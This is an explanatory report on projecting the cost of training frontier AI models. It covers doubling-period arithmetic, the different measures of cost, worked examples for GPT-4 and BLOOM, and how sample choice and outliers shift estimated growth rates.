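# Projecting the cost of training frontier AI models when cost growth slows

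## What a training-cost projection is and what a slowdown means

A training-cost projection estimates what the largest AI models will cost to train in future years. It starts with the cost of a recent model and applies an assumed growth rate. The results help predict whether many companies, a few very rich ones, or only governments will be able to build such models.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the cost doubles in under ten months and grows more than 6,000-fold in ten years. No company's budget grows that fast for long, so a projection more than a few years ahead needs some account of how the growth slows.

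### Frontier models and the reason for spending more on them

A frontier model is one of the most compute-intensive models of its time. Cottier and colleagues define the group as the ten models with the most training compute at the moment of release. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the main published example of a projection with a slowdown. It lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as frontier models of early 2024, but each drops out of the group as larger models appear. A projection of frontier costs therefore tracks the cost of training whichever models use the most compute at the time, not the cost of any particular product. While frontier costs rise, the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls as chips and algorithms improve, by roughly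 a thousandfold in five years according to Scharre's estimate.

Developers train a model by having it process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that developers first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. "The cost of training" usually means the cost of the final run alone, as it does here unless otherwise stated.

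Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, how much of their capacity the run uses, and how long the run lasts. Scharre adopts an estimate of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. With the same chips, doubling the compute roughly doubles the cost. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar (better price-performance), so cost rises more slowly than compute when developers switch to them.

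Developers keep buying more compute because it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", empirical curves showing that a model's loss (its error on test data) falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. Scharre cites work by Owen (2023), who found that average performance across many tasks is fairly predictable from scale, but performance on individual tasks is highly variable. The research group Epoch AI writes in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard it updated in November 2026, that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale" and that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The scaling laws relate compute to error, not revenue, so the next run may not pay for itself. This is one reason spending could slow even if the laws hold.

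### Three ways to state the same growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling period, T, is the time it takes to double. With Scharre's estimated doubling period of 9.7 months, a cost of $50 million becomes $100 million after 9.7 months, $200 million after 19.4 and $400 million after 29.1.

Other authors state the same growth as a yearly multiple, or in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. With T in months, the conversions are:

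- yearly multiple = 2^(12/T)
- OOMs per year = log10(yearly multiple) = 3.61/T
- T = 12/log2(yearly multiple)

With a doubling time of T = 9.7 months, the cost doubles 12/9.7 = 1.237 times a year. Since 2^1.237 = 2.36, the cost grows about 2.4x a year. That is log₁₀(2.36) = 0.37 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so the cost takes about two years and eight months to rise tenfold.

| Growing quantity | Doubling period | Yearly multiple | OOMs per year |
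|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 5x | 0.70 |
| Training cost, 2026 figure (Epoch AI) | 6.6 months | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| Training cost, 2024 figure (Scharre) | 9.7 months | 2.4x | 0.37 |
| Anything that doubles yearly | 12 months | 2x | 0.30 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 1.49x | 0.17 |
| Anything that doubles every three years | 36 months | 1.26x | 0.10 |

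OOMs are the easiest unit to calculate with because you can add and subtract them. Compute growth equals spending growth plus price-performance growth, so an analyst who knows two of the three can calculate the other. Scharre calculated his 9.7 months this way because few developers publish what their runs cost.

It is best to round doubling times only at the end of a calculation. Cottier and colleagues give a doubling time of 9 months for growth of 2.4x a year, although 2.4x works out at 9.5 months. Over the roughly eleven doublings between $50 million and $100 billion, using 9 months instead of 9.7 brings the projected date forward by nearly eight months.

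In the table, Epoch AI's growth rate for training costs, 3.5x a year, is much faster than Scharre's 2.4x. The example that follows uses Scharre's doubling time of 9.7 months because Scharre's whole projection depends on it, not because it is the latest figure.

### The constant-rate projection

If the doubling period never changes, the cost after t years is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(12t/T)

where C0 is the starting cost and T is again in months. To find when the cost reaches some level L, turn the formula round:

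t = (T/12) × log2(L/C0)

Scharre starts from a cost of $50 million for GPT-4's final run in 2022. Ten billion dollars is 200 times that, or 7.64 doublings. At 9.7 months per doubling, the cost reaches $10 billion after 74 months, or 6.2 years. That is in 2028, the year Scharre also gives. One hundred billion dollars is 2,000 times the starting cost, or 10.97 doublings, which takes 8.9 years, until around the end of 2030.

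Those dates are counted from the start of 2022. Counting from the middle of the year makes each one six months later, which moves the $100 billion date into 2031. A projection that names a month without giving its starting month is less precise than it looks. All of Scharre's figures are in constant 2022 dollars, so the growth excludes inflation.

### Why the line has to bend

Extended further, the same formula gives $600 billion in 2033 and $8 trillion in 2036. Scharre compares the projected cost with a US economy of $23 trillion. Starting from $50 million, the cost exceeds that amount after 18.8 doublings, early in 2037.

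Economic growth barely delays the crossing. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects real output to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). At that rate, an economy takes 39 years to double. If the $23 trillion economy grows at 1.8% a year from 2022 onwards, the crossing comes about four months later. Debt figures from the House Budget Committee (2026) imply an economy of roughly $47 trillion in 2036. Even with that much larger figure, which includes future inflation, unlike the cost line, the crossing moves only to 2038.

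So cost growth slows before the late 2030s. The argument does not show that it slows before costs reach $100 billion, which the constant-rate projection reaches more than six years earlier. Showing that would require a limit that takes effect sooner, and the obvious candidate is how much money companies can raise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. This covers the whole industry and is far more than any single training run costs, but the runs need the hardware. If the spending doubled every year, it would equal about 96% of today's US GDP after five years.

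Epoch AI allows for one exception, in which AI speeds up economic growth so much that the economy keeps pace with the spending. Forecasters who expect this have reason to project a later slowdown, but others have to project one within a few years, at least for the industry's total spending. The cost of a single training run could keep growing for a while after that if it took a larger share of the total.

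### What slows and what keeps rising

Writers use the term "doubling rate" inconsistently. Scharre writes that the "doubling rate" increases by 1.5 months per year, while other writers would call the same change a declining doubling rate. Both phrases mean that the doubling period gets longer, so growth slows. Readers can tell which meaning an author intends from the unit, since a figure in months is a period.

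In a slowdown in this sense, costs still rise every year, but by a smaller percentage than the year before. Costs that double every 9.7 months rise 136% in a year. The yearly rise is 100% with a doubling period of 12 months, 41% with 24 months, and 26% with 36 months. The yearly increase in dollars can still grow as the percentage falls. A 136% rise adds $68 million to the cost of a $50 million run, while a 26% rise adds $26 billion to the cost of a $100 billion run.

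OpenAI's data centres provide a real example, though the figures are for electrical capacity, not training cost. Capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, growth will have slowed to 2.5x a year. Capacity would then double about every 9.1 months instead of every 7.6. Yet OpenAI would add about 5 gigawatts a year on average in 2026 and 2027, compared with 1.3 in 2025.

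When cost growth slows, compute growth slows proportionally less. Even if spending on the largest runs stopped growing, better chips would let each year's run use about 50% more compute than the last, assuming price-performance kept improving at its recent pace.

### Building a projection, and what kind of claim it is

The work has five steps.

1. Choose which cost to project. The candidates differ enormously: for GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million, and the share of its value that the final run used up, plus energy, at $40 million.
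2. Estimate how fast that same cost is growing now.
3. Choose a form for the slowdown, and a rate. Scharre lengthens the doubling period by 1.5 months each year, which moves the $10 billion date from 2028 to 2033 and the $100 billion date to 2041.
4. Compute the crossing dates, meaning the dates on which the projected cost reaches the levels of interest.
5. Test them, by changing one assumption at a time and by comparing the early years of the projection with what developers have since spent.

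The third step has the least data behind it and strongly affects the later dates. Scharre himself calls his rate of lengthening arbitrary.

A projection is what follows from a set of assumptions, while a prediction is what its author expects to happen. People who quote projected training costs often lose this distinction. Scharre writes that his constant-rate figures are "not intended as predictions", and in the same report he argues that the trend behind them cannot last. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar calculation, in which training costs would overtake the US economy as early as June 2026, to show that the trend would break before then.

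Official economic forecasts fall between the two. CBO (2026) assumes that current law stays in place, so its figures are conditional, but it also aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and warns that the figures are highly uncertain. Scharre's tapered figures are also conditional, but he doesn't aim for the middle of the likely range, since he chose the rate of lengthening as an illustration.

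Whether a figure is a prediction or a projection affects how one can dispute it. If someone predicts a $100 billion training run in 2041 and it happens in 2032, the prediction was wrong. If someone projects it, the arithmetic may have been correct, and the error lies in the starting cost, the growth rate or the assumed slowdown. "$100 billion by 2041" on its own is a prediction, but it becomes a projection when stated with its assumptions: a starting cost of $50 million in 2022 and a doubling period of 9.7 months that lengthens by 1.5 months a year.

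## Choosing which cost to project and the figure to start from

The gap between the $40 million and $800 million figures for GPT-4 comes mostly from counting different things. Four measures are in common use:

- The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price that one run uses up. Most estimates add the electricity.
- The cloud rental price is what the same hours on the same chips would cost from a company that rents out computers, such as Microsoft or Google.
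- The development cost covers the final run, the experiments around it and the pay of the research staff.
- The cluster capital cost is the full purchase price of the computers, which go on to other work when the run ends.

A projection's starting cost and growth rate need to use the same measure of cost. The largest figure for GPT-4 is twenty times the smallest, a gap of more than four doublings, so mixing measures can change the projection more than any assumption about the slowdown.

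### Working out an amortised cost

The simplest method spreads the purchase price evenly over the hardware's useful life:

amortised cost = price of the cluster × (length of the run / lifetime of the hardware)

BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, is a good example because its developers published the details. They used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 1,161,261 chip-hours, or 126 days per chip. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of an A100 by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server, and by another 1.23 to cover the network that joins the servers. That makes about $30,600 per chip and $11.8 million for the cluster. If the hardware lasts four years, the run uses 8.6% of its life, so the hardware cost of the run is $1.0 million. That cost would be $1.35 million with a three-year life and $0.68 million with a six-year life.

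Nobody knows the lifetime in advance, and chips lose most of their value because better ones come out, not because they break. Cottier and colleagues therefore drop the fixed lifetime and let the value fall by 0.14 OOMs a year, the rate at which they took price-performance to be improving. A chip worth $100 is then worth $72 a year later. Their calculation has two steps:

start value per chip = purchase cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

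amortised cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is 0.32, so a chip loses about 32% of its starting value per year of work, equivalent to a lifetime of 3.1 years. The second formula is an approximation that works for short runs. For a full-year run, it gives 32%, but the exact answer is 28%.

Suppose the BLOOM run began a year and a half after A100s reached buyers. By then, each chip's value had fallen from $30,600 to $18,900. The run took 132.6 chip-years, so the amortised hardware cost is 18,900 × 132.6 × 0.32, or about $810,000 using the unrounded value of 0.32.

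Electricity adds only about $70,000, for a total of $880,000. This estimate assumes that each chip, with its share of the server, has a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts and draws 75% of that on average, that cooling and power distribution add a quarter to the electricity used, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents. Cottier and colleagues give $0.8 million for this run in one sentence and $900,000 in another.

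BLOOM also allows a rare check against real spending. The whole project cost about $3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate is roughly a quarter too low, and the cloud estimate of $1.99 million is about two-thirds too high. For Meta's OPT-175B, both estimates were too low. Its training log records a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, while the cloud estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate was $0.7 million. Two small models are weak evidence, but they suggest that amortised estimates tend to be too low.

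### What the 2024 cost study measured

Cottier and colleagues applied the amortised method to 41 frontier models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, using a database they built of 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. For 36 of the models they also calculated a cloud price, the rental price per chip-hour times the number of chip-hours. On average, the cloud price was about twice the amortised cost. Large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals, so Cottier and colleagues trust cloud prices more for growth rates than for the cost of any one model.

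On average, the chips make up 44% of the amortised cost. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. These figures exclude the buildings, the people who run them and the purchase of training data.

Development cost took more work to estimate, and the paper does so for only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Excluding company shares given to staff, the staff portion drops to 19–33%. Epoch AI's online summary of the paper gives 67%, not 64%, as the top of the hardware range.

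The staff estimates rely on guesswork. For GPT-4, the authors took the 284 people OpenAI credited, assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of a full-time job on the model, and used a median cost of $330,000 per full-time year. Gemini Ultra has 941 credited contributors and the highest staff share, 49%, which the authors consider unusually high.

To cover experiments, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this factor was also limited. The OPT team had put its total compute at roughly twice that of the main run, and the smaller versions of BLOOM used about 63% of that project's compute.

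More recent evidence points to a factor much larger than 2.2. Final runs took a tenth of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, and Denain and Wu found shares of 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Total R&D compute spending is therefore between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. Part of the difference arises because a company's R&D budget includes research that never leads to a released model. Either way, multiplying every year of a final-run projection by 2.2 is not a reliable way to project development cost.

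The cost of training Google's models is also harder to estimate because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them, so they have no market price. The estimate for the TPU v4 is about $5,200, the geometric mean of an estimated manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and an estimated price of about $12,100 for a comparable Nvidia chip. The $30 million figure for Gemini Ultra depends on this kind of compromise. A projection that starts from a Google model may partly reflect how cheaply Google gets its chips.

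### GPT-4 under each measure

Scharre's $50 million figure for GPT-4 comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the cost at "more than" $100 million. The table lists both, along with the figures from Cottier and colleagues and two calculated from their averages.

| Figure for GPT-4 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | $40 million | Final run, hardware and energy |
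| Scharre's starting cost | $50 million | Final run |
| Cloud rental price | about $80 million | Final run, taking the average ratio of two to one |
| Amortised hardware over the whole development | $90 million | Final run and experiments, without staff |
| Altman's remark | over $100 million | Unclear |
| Development cost | about $140–190 million | Final run, experiments and staff, if hardware was 47–64% of the total |
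| Cluster capital cost | $800 million | Purchase of all the hardware |

Altman's figure fits well as a development cost, but it could also be the cost of the final run alone, because the amortised estimate is so uncertain. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure for models trained on ordinary graphics chips, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The chip price and the number of chip-hours cause most of that uncertainty. The depreciation rate matters less. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 OOMs a year reduces costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increases them by 10%.

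A projection of final training runs can reasonably start from either $40 million or $50 million, and the choice shifts the dates by only a few months. Altman's $100 million is a poor starting figure for it because the 2.4x growth rate describes amortised costs, and Altman may have been counting something else.

### Estimates for the models of 2025 and 2026

Someone making a projection now has no reason to start in 2022, but the cost of more recent runs is harder to estimate because leading developers seldom publish how many chips they used or how long a run lasted.

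The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments, puts the cost of current training runs at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1–10 billion. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database, leads to a similar figure for current runs. It shows the amortised cost of the most expensive run to date rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, from $40 million to about $400 million.

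The chart can only include models that have a cost estimate, and many important ones don't. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, and that many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. None of the seven highest compute estimates is for an Anthropic model, which may reflect missing data more than Anthropic's spending. The true frontier could therefore be more expensive than the chart suggests, and later estimates could raise the charted figure.

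For individual models, the evidence mostly gives limits and ranges. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024. That total covers several models, including GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5's final run cost less than that. They estimate that the final run for Hailuo 02, MiniMax's 2025 video model, cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Hailuo 02 cost far less than frontier models, but the tenfold width of that interval shows how uncertain estimates can be when developers disclose little.

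GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate in the database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP according to Our World in Data. That is 45 times Scharre's figure for GPT-4. At GPT-4's amortised cost per operation, training it would have cost $1.8 billion. But chips have improved since GPT-4, and if their price-performance rose by 1.49x a year (the pace Epoch AI reports since 2023) for four years, the cost would be about $360 million.

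Rental prices give a much higher answer. Denain and Wu convert compute into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The calculation assumes Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and a utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) of 15–35% for ordinary training. The midpoints of both ranges give a cost of $2.4 billion for GPT-6 Astra's compute, and the extremes give $1.1 billion and $5.3 billion. These inputs suit Chinese companies renting an older chip, so they probably overstate OpenAI's cost by a lot. Still, the two methods give costs that differ by a factor of more than six for the same compute estimate.

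About $500 million seems a reasonable starting figure for projecting amortised training cost from 2026, as long as the author treats it as uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

### What company accounts add

Company disclosures are more reliable than outside estimates, but they cover a whole company rather than a single training run. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which went to serving customers. For the third quarter alone, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the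 company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Anthropic's $4.1 billion includes experiments, failed runs and several releases, so it is not the cost of a single Claude model.

The accounts allow a rough check. If two-thirds of Anthropic's $8.9 billion went to R&D, the company spent about $6 billion on R&D in six months. Applying the 10–23% share that Denain and Wu found at three other companies gives $0.6–1.4 billion for all of Anthropic's final runs in that half-year. Spread over a few models, that is consistent with a cost of several hundred million dollars for the largest, though Anthropic's share could easily be different.

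Executives' remarks deserve more caution. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. That is twice the estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 combined. Amodei may have known of a larger run elsewhere or counted more than the amortised cost of the final run.

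### The price of a cluster and the cost of a run

The most tempting mistake is to compare a cluster's purchase price with the cost of a training run. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. The hardware cost of leading systems had grown 1.9x a year since 2019. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips and hardware costing $200 billion.

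The $200 billion figure for 2030 is the cost of a machine that will work for years, and a single training run uses up only part of the machine's value. The figure therefore doesn't show that Scharre's projection with tapering cost growth, which puts a $100 billion run in 2041, is more than a decade too late.

There are two easy ways to convert the $200 billion cluster price into the cost of a training run. GPT-4's amortised cost was 5% of its cluster's price, and 5% of $200 billion is $10 billion. Alternatively, a new cluster that spends 100 days on one run loses about 8.8% of its value at the depreciation rate above, or $18 billion. The supercomputer trend therefore implies a run of perhaps $10–18 billion in 2030. That is only about three years before Scharre's tapered date for $10 billion, 2033, and later than the constant-rate date of 2028.

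Neither conversion is exact, because the developer may use only part of the cluster for the run, which lowers the cost, or link several sites, which raises it. Pilz and colleagues expect some developers to train across several sites because the 2030 system would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. Their data also cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they include about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

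By the same ratios, a run with an amortised cost of $100 billion needs a cluster worth between $1.1 trillion and $2 trillion. Projecting such a run means assuming that somebody can finance that cluster.

A cluster's price also depends on what it includes. The $200 billion covers chips, servers and networking but not the building. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Nine gigawatts at that price would cost $342 billion.

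Capital cost is the better measure for judging who can afford to enter the field, because a newcomer has to raise the whole sum or find a company that will buy the hardware and rent it to them. Amortised cost is better for judging whether a particular model pays for itself.

### Constant dollars

Inflation makes old costs look smaller than they were, so analysts restate every amount in the prices of one year, using a general price index. They should not use an index of chip prices, because that would turn a measure of spending into something closer to a measure of compute.

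Scharre uses 2022 dollars, Poleg uses 2023 dollars, and Pilz and colleagues use 2025 dollars, while company accounts record what the company paid at the time. Over a few years, the difference this makes is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. If inflation averaged 3% a year, $200 billion in 2025 dollars would be $183 billion in 2022 dollars.

Whether to adjust for inflation matters more for distant dates. With 2% inflation, $100 billion in 2022 dollars becomes $146 billion in 2041 prices. Costs that double every 9.7 months grow by that 46% in about five months, while costs that double every three years take about 20 months. A slowdown therefore makes the choice of dollars more important, and newspapers will report the first "$100 billion run" well before a run costs $100 billion in 2022 dollars.

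### What counts as one run

All of this assumes that we can tell where a training run begins and ends. This was fairly easy for GPT-4's generation because developers did most of the training in a long first stage called pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and then made smaller adjustments.

Developers now also put substantial compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Chips work less efficiently while the model generates these attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, and 1–10% in their appendix. At the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs twice as much as one in pre-training under the first assumption, and four and a half times as much under the second. Two models with equal training compute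 can therefore have quite different costs.

A developer can also pre-train one base model and build several products on it. For example, a developer might spend $300 million on a base model and $100 million on each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, all starting from that base and each producing a released model. The total is $600 million. Counting the full cost of the base model for every released model gives $400 million each and an incorrect total of $1.2 billion. Splitting the base model's cost evenly gives $200 million each. Assigning it only to the first released model gives $400 million for that model and $100 million for each of the others.

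Cottier and colleagues avoid double counting by leaving out fine-tuned versions of models that they list separately. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and later training, but count a shared base only once. That works for adding up a company's spending. For tracking the cost of the frontier, it makes more sense to include the full cost of the base in each model's figure, because a competitor starting from nothing would have to pay for both stages. Those figures shouldn't then be added together, since the total would count a shared base more than once. If the base is counted only once, the first model built on it might be listed at $400 million and the third at $100 million, and a projection that starts from the first and is checked against the third would show a fall in costs that never happened.

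## Estimating how fast costs double now

The date when a frontier training run will cost $10 billion depends heavily on how fast costs are growing now. Starting from $500 million in 2026, the cost would reach $10 billion in about two and a half years if it doubles every 7 months, but would take more than three and a half years if it doubles every 10 months. Analysts estimate the current doubling period, T0, either by subtracting the rate of hardware progress from the growth rate of training compute or by fitting a line to the estimated costs of past models.

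### Subtracting hardware progress from compute growth

Cost growth is compute growth minus price-performance growth. In doublings per month:

1/T(cost) = 1/T(compute) − 1/T(price-performance)

Scharre uses a compute doubling period of 7.0 months, based on 47 large models trained between 2015 and 2023. For price-performance, he uses a doubling period of 25.2 months, based on 47 machine-learning chips released between 2010 and 2023.

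1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 0.1429 − 0.0397 = 0.1032 = 1/9.7

Subtracting the periods themselves (25.2 − 7.0) gives a meaningless number, because a longer period means slower growth.

The 95% intervals for the doubling times are 5.7 to 8.6 months for compute and 1.6 to 2.91 years for price-performance. Most of the uncertainty in the cost estimate comes from compute. Scharre's interval for cost, 7.3 to 13.5 months, matches the result of converting these limits to doublings per month and combining the errors in quadrature (taking the square root of the sum of their squares), which assumes that the errors are independent. Pairing the worst cases instead would give 6.8 to 15.6 months.

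The subtraction also works only if developers' chips improve as fast as the chips on the market. Developers train on hardware that is months or years old, but a constant delay doesn't change the rate of improvement. Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) tested this on 48 models trained on Nvidia chips. Using the actual chips instead of the market trend roughly doubled the estimated costs but left their growth rate unchanged.

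Changes in how well developers use their chips matter more. In a breakdown of compute growth since 2018, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1x a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2) among the 22 models with data. If that is right, Scharre's cost growth of 2.4x a year falls to about 2.1x. Switching to less precise number formats, which let a chip perform more operations per second, also lowers the estimate when the price-performance trend leaves it out.

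### Fitting a line to estimated costs

The direct method needs a cost estimate and a release date for each model. The analyst takes the logarithm of each cost and fits a straight line by least squares:

log10(cost) = a + b × (release date in years)

The slope b is the growth rate in OOMs per year, so the doubling period is 3.61/b months. Cottier and colleagues fitted this line to three sets of estimates:

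| Cost estimates used | Models | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling period (90% interval) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | 41 | 2.4x (2.0–2.9) | 9 months (8–12) | 0.58 |
| Amortised cost, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0x (2.4–3.7) | 8 months (6–10) | 0.77 |
| Cloud rental price | 36 | 2.5x (2.1–3.1) | 9 months (7–11) | 0.66 |

The paper's text gives 2.9x for the second row, not 3.0x. Over ten years, growth of 3.0x a year leads to costs about nine times higher than growth of 2.4x a year. One reason to prefer the faster rate is that it excludes models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are uncertain. But excluding them removes almost half the sample, including some of the largest models of their time.

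The R² of 0.58 means that release date accounts for 58% of the variation in log cost, and many models lie far from the line. The line also runs through the middle of the frontier group, so using its slope to project the cost of the most expensive run assumes that costs at the top grow at the same pace as those in the middle.

Cottier and colleagues got similar growth rates when they defined the frontier as the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10, and when they changed the depreciation rate. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarised an earlier version of the work, which used 45 models and also found 2.4x. The earlier version's interval of 2.0 to 3.1 is a 95% interval, so it should be wider than the 90% interval in the table.

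Scharre's 9.7 months and this paper's 9 are close, but they are not independent estimates because both rely on Epoch AI's database. Where a developer hasn't published its chip-hours, Cottier and colleagues can work them out from the estimated training compute, so an error in the compute estimates would affect both methods.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated costs for 124 notable AI systems released between 2009 and 2022 and found growth of 0.51 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. For the 48 systems whose Nvidia chips were known, growth was 0.44 OOMs a year. A weighted mixture of the two results gave the study's headline figure of 0.49, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. For 25 "large-scale" systems released since late 2015, growth was only 0.2, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4.

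Costs double every 7.4 months if they grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and every 18 months if they grow by 0.2. The cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to $100 billion in less than five years at the faster rate and in more than eleven at the slower one. The study's forecast of a $233 billion run by 2040 used the slower rate.

The two figures can't both hold for long, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than large-scale ones. The gap comes mainly from how the study chose the large-scale group, which consisted of systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their date, relative to the trend for all systems. Cottier and colleagues later found that this kind of selection makes the group's trend artificially flat by leaving out many of the earlier, cheaper models. Partly for this reason, they switched to selecting the top 10 models at release.

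Outliers made the slope flatter still. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017, cost about $1.5 million by the 2023 study's estimate. That was 3.7 OOMs, or about 5,000 times, above the trend line for all systems. No system in the study beat its cost for about four years. The formula for the slope explains why such a point matters so much:

b = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)²

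Here t is a model's release date and y is the logarithm of its cost. A model's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the middle of the period, so an expensive model near the start makes growth look slower. Epoch AI also refitted the full sample over different periods. Starting in September 2015 gave 0.44 OOMs a year, and starting in late October 2017, just after the last AlphaGo system, gave 0.58. The intervals are wide and overlap, but starting two years later cut the estimated doubling period from 8.2 months to 6.2.

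Statistics alone can't settle whether AlphaGo Zero belongs in the sample. In an analysis of compute trends up to May 2024, another Epoch AI team left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual then. The 2023 study kept them because the most important future systems may also be unusually expensive for their time. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning for language models too, so the argument for leaving out the AlphaGo systems is weaker than it was in 2024.

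### Why the compute estimate went from 3.4 months to 7

The indirect method has the same problem, because its main input is also a fitted trend. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Scharre lists the later revisions. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 6 months for 98 models from 2010 to 2022, and about 10 months for a group of large-scale models that began in late 2015. Epoch AI's 2023 update gave 6.3 months for all models since 2010 and 7.0 months for large ones, which is the figure Scharre used.

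Part of the sharp slowdown in these figures is real, but part comes from comparing different sets of models over different periods. The 2018 estimate followed the largest models and stopped soon after AlphaGo Zero, an outlier that made growth look faster because it came near the end of the period. The AlphaGo systems came near the start of the large-scale trend, so they made its growth look slower.

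With a fixed definition of frontier models, the slowdown is much smaller than the change in doubling time from 3.4 to 7 months suggests. Using the top 10 models at release throughout, Epoch AI found that frontier compute grew 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months. From 2018 to May 2024 it grew 4.2x a year, doubling every 5.8 months. Changing the definition can also shorten the estimated doubling time. It was 10 months for large-scale models but 5.8 months under the top-10 rule, although the two periods overlap for several years.

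A doubling period is hard to use unless you know which models and years it covers and how the analyst treated outliers. The difference between a 3.4-month figure in one paper and a 7-month figure in another mostly reflects the change of sample, rather than how fast the doubling period is lengthening.

### Bringing the inputs up to date

The figures on Epoch AI's dashboard, 5x a year for compute and 1.49x for price-performance, imply cost growth of 3.4x a year:

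T0 = 12 / log2(5 / 1.49) = 6.9 months

The 90% interval for compute is 4x to 6x, according to another Epoch AI summary, and the interval for price-performance is 1.36x to 1.66x. Combining the errors in quadrature, as before, gives a 90% interval of roughly 5.9 to 8.6 months for T0. This interval includes the 6.6 months implied by the dashboard's figure for cost growth, but not Scharre's 9.7 months.

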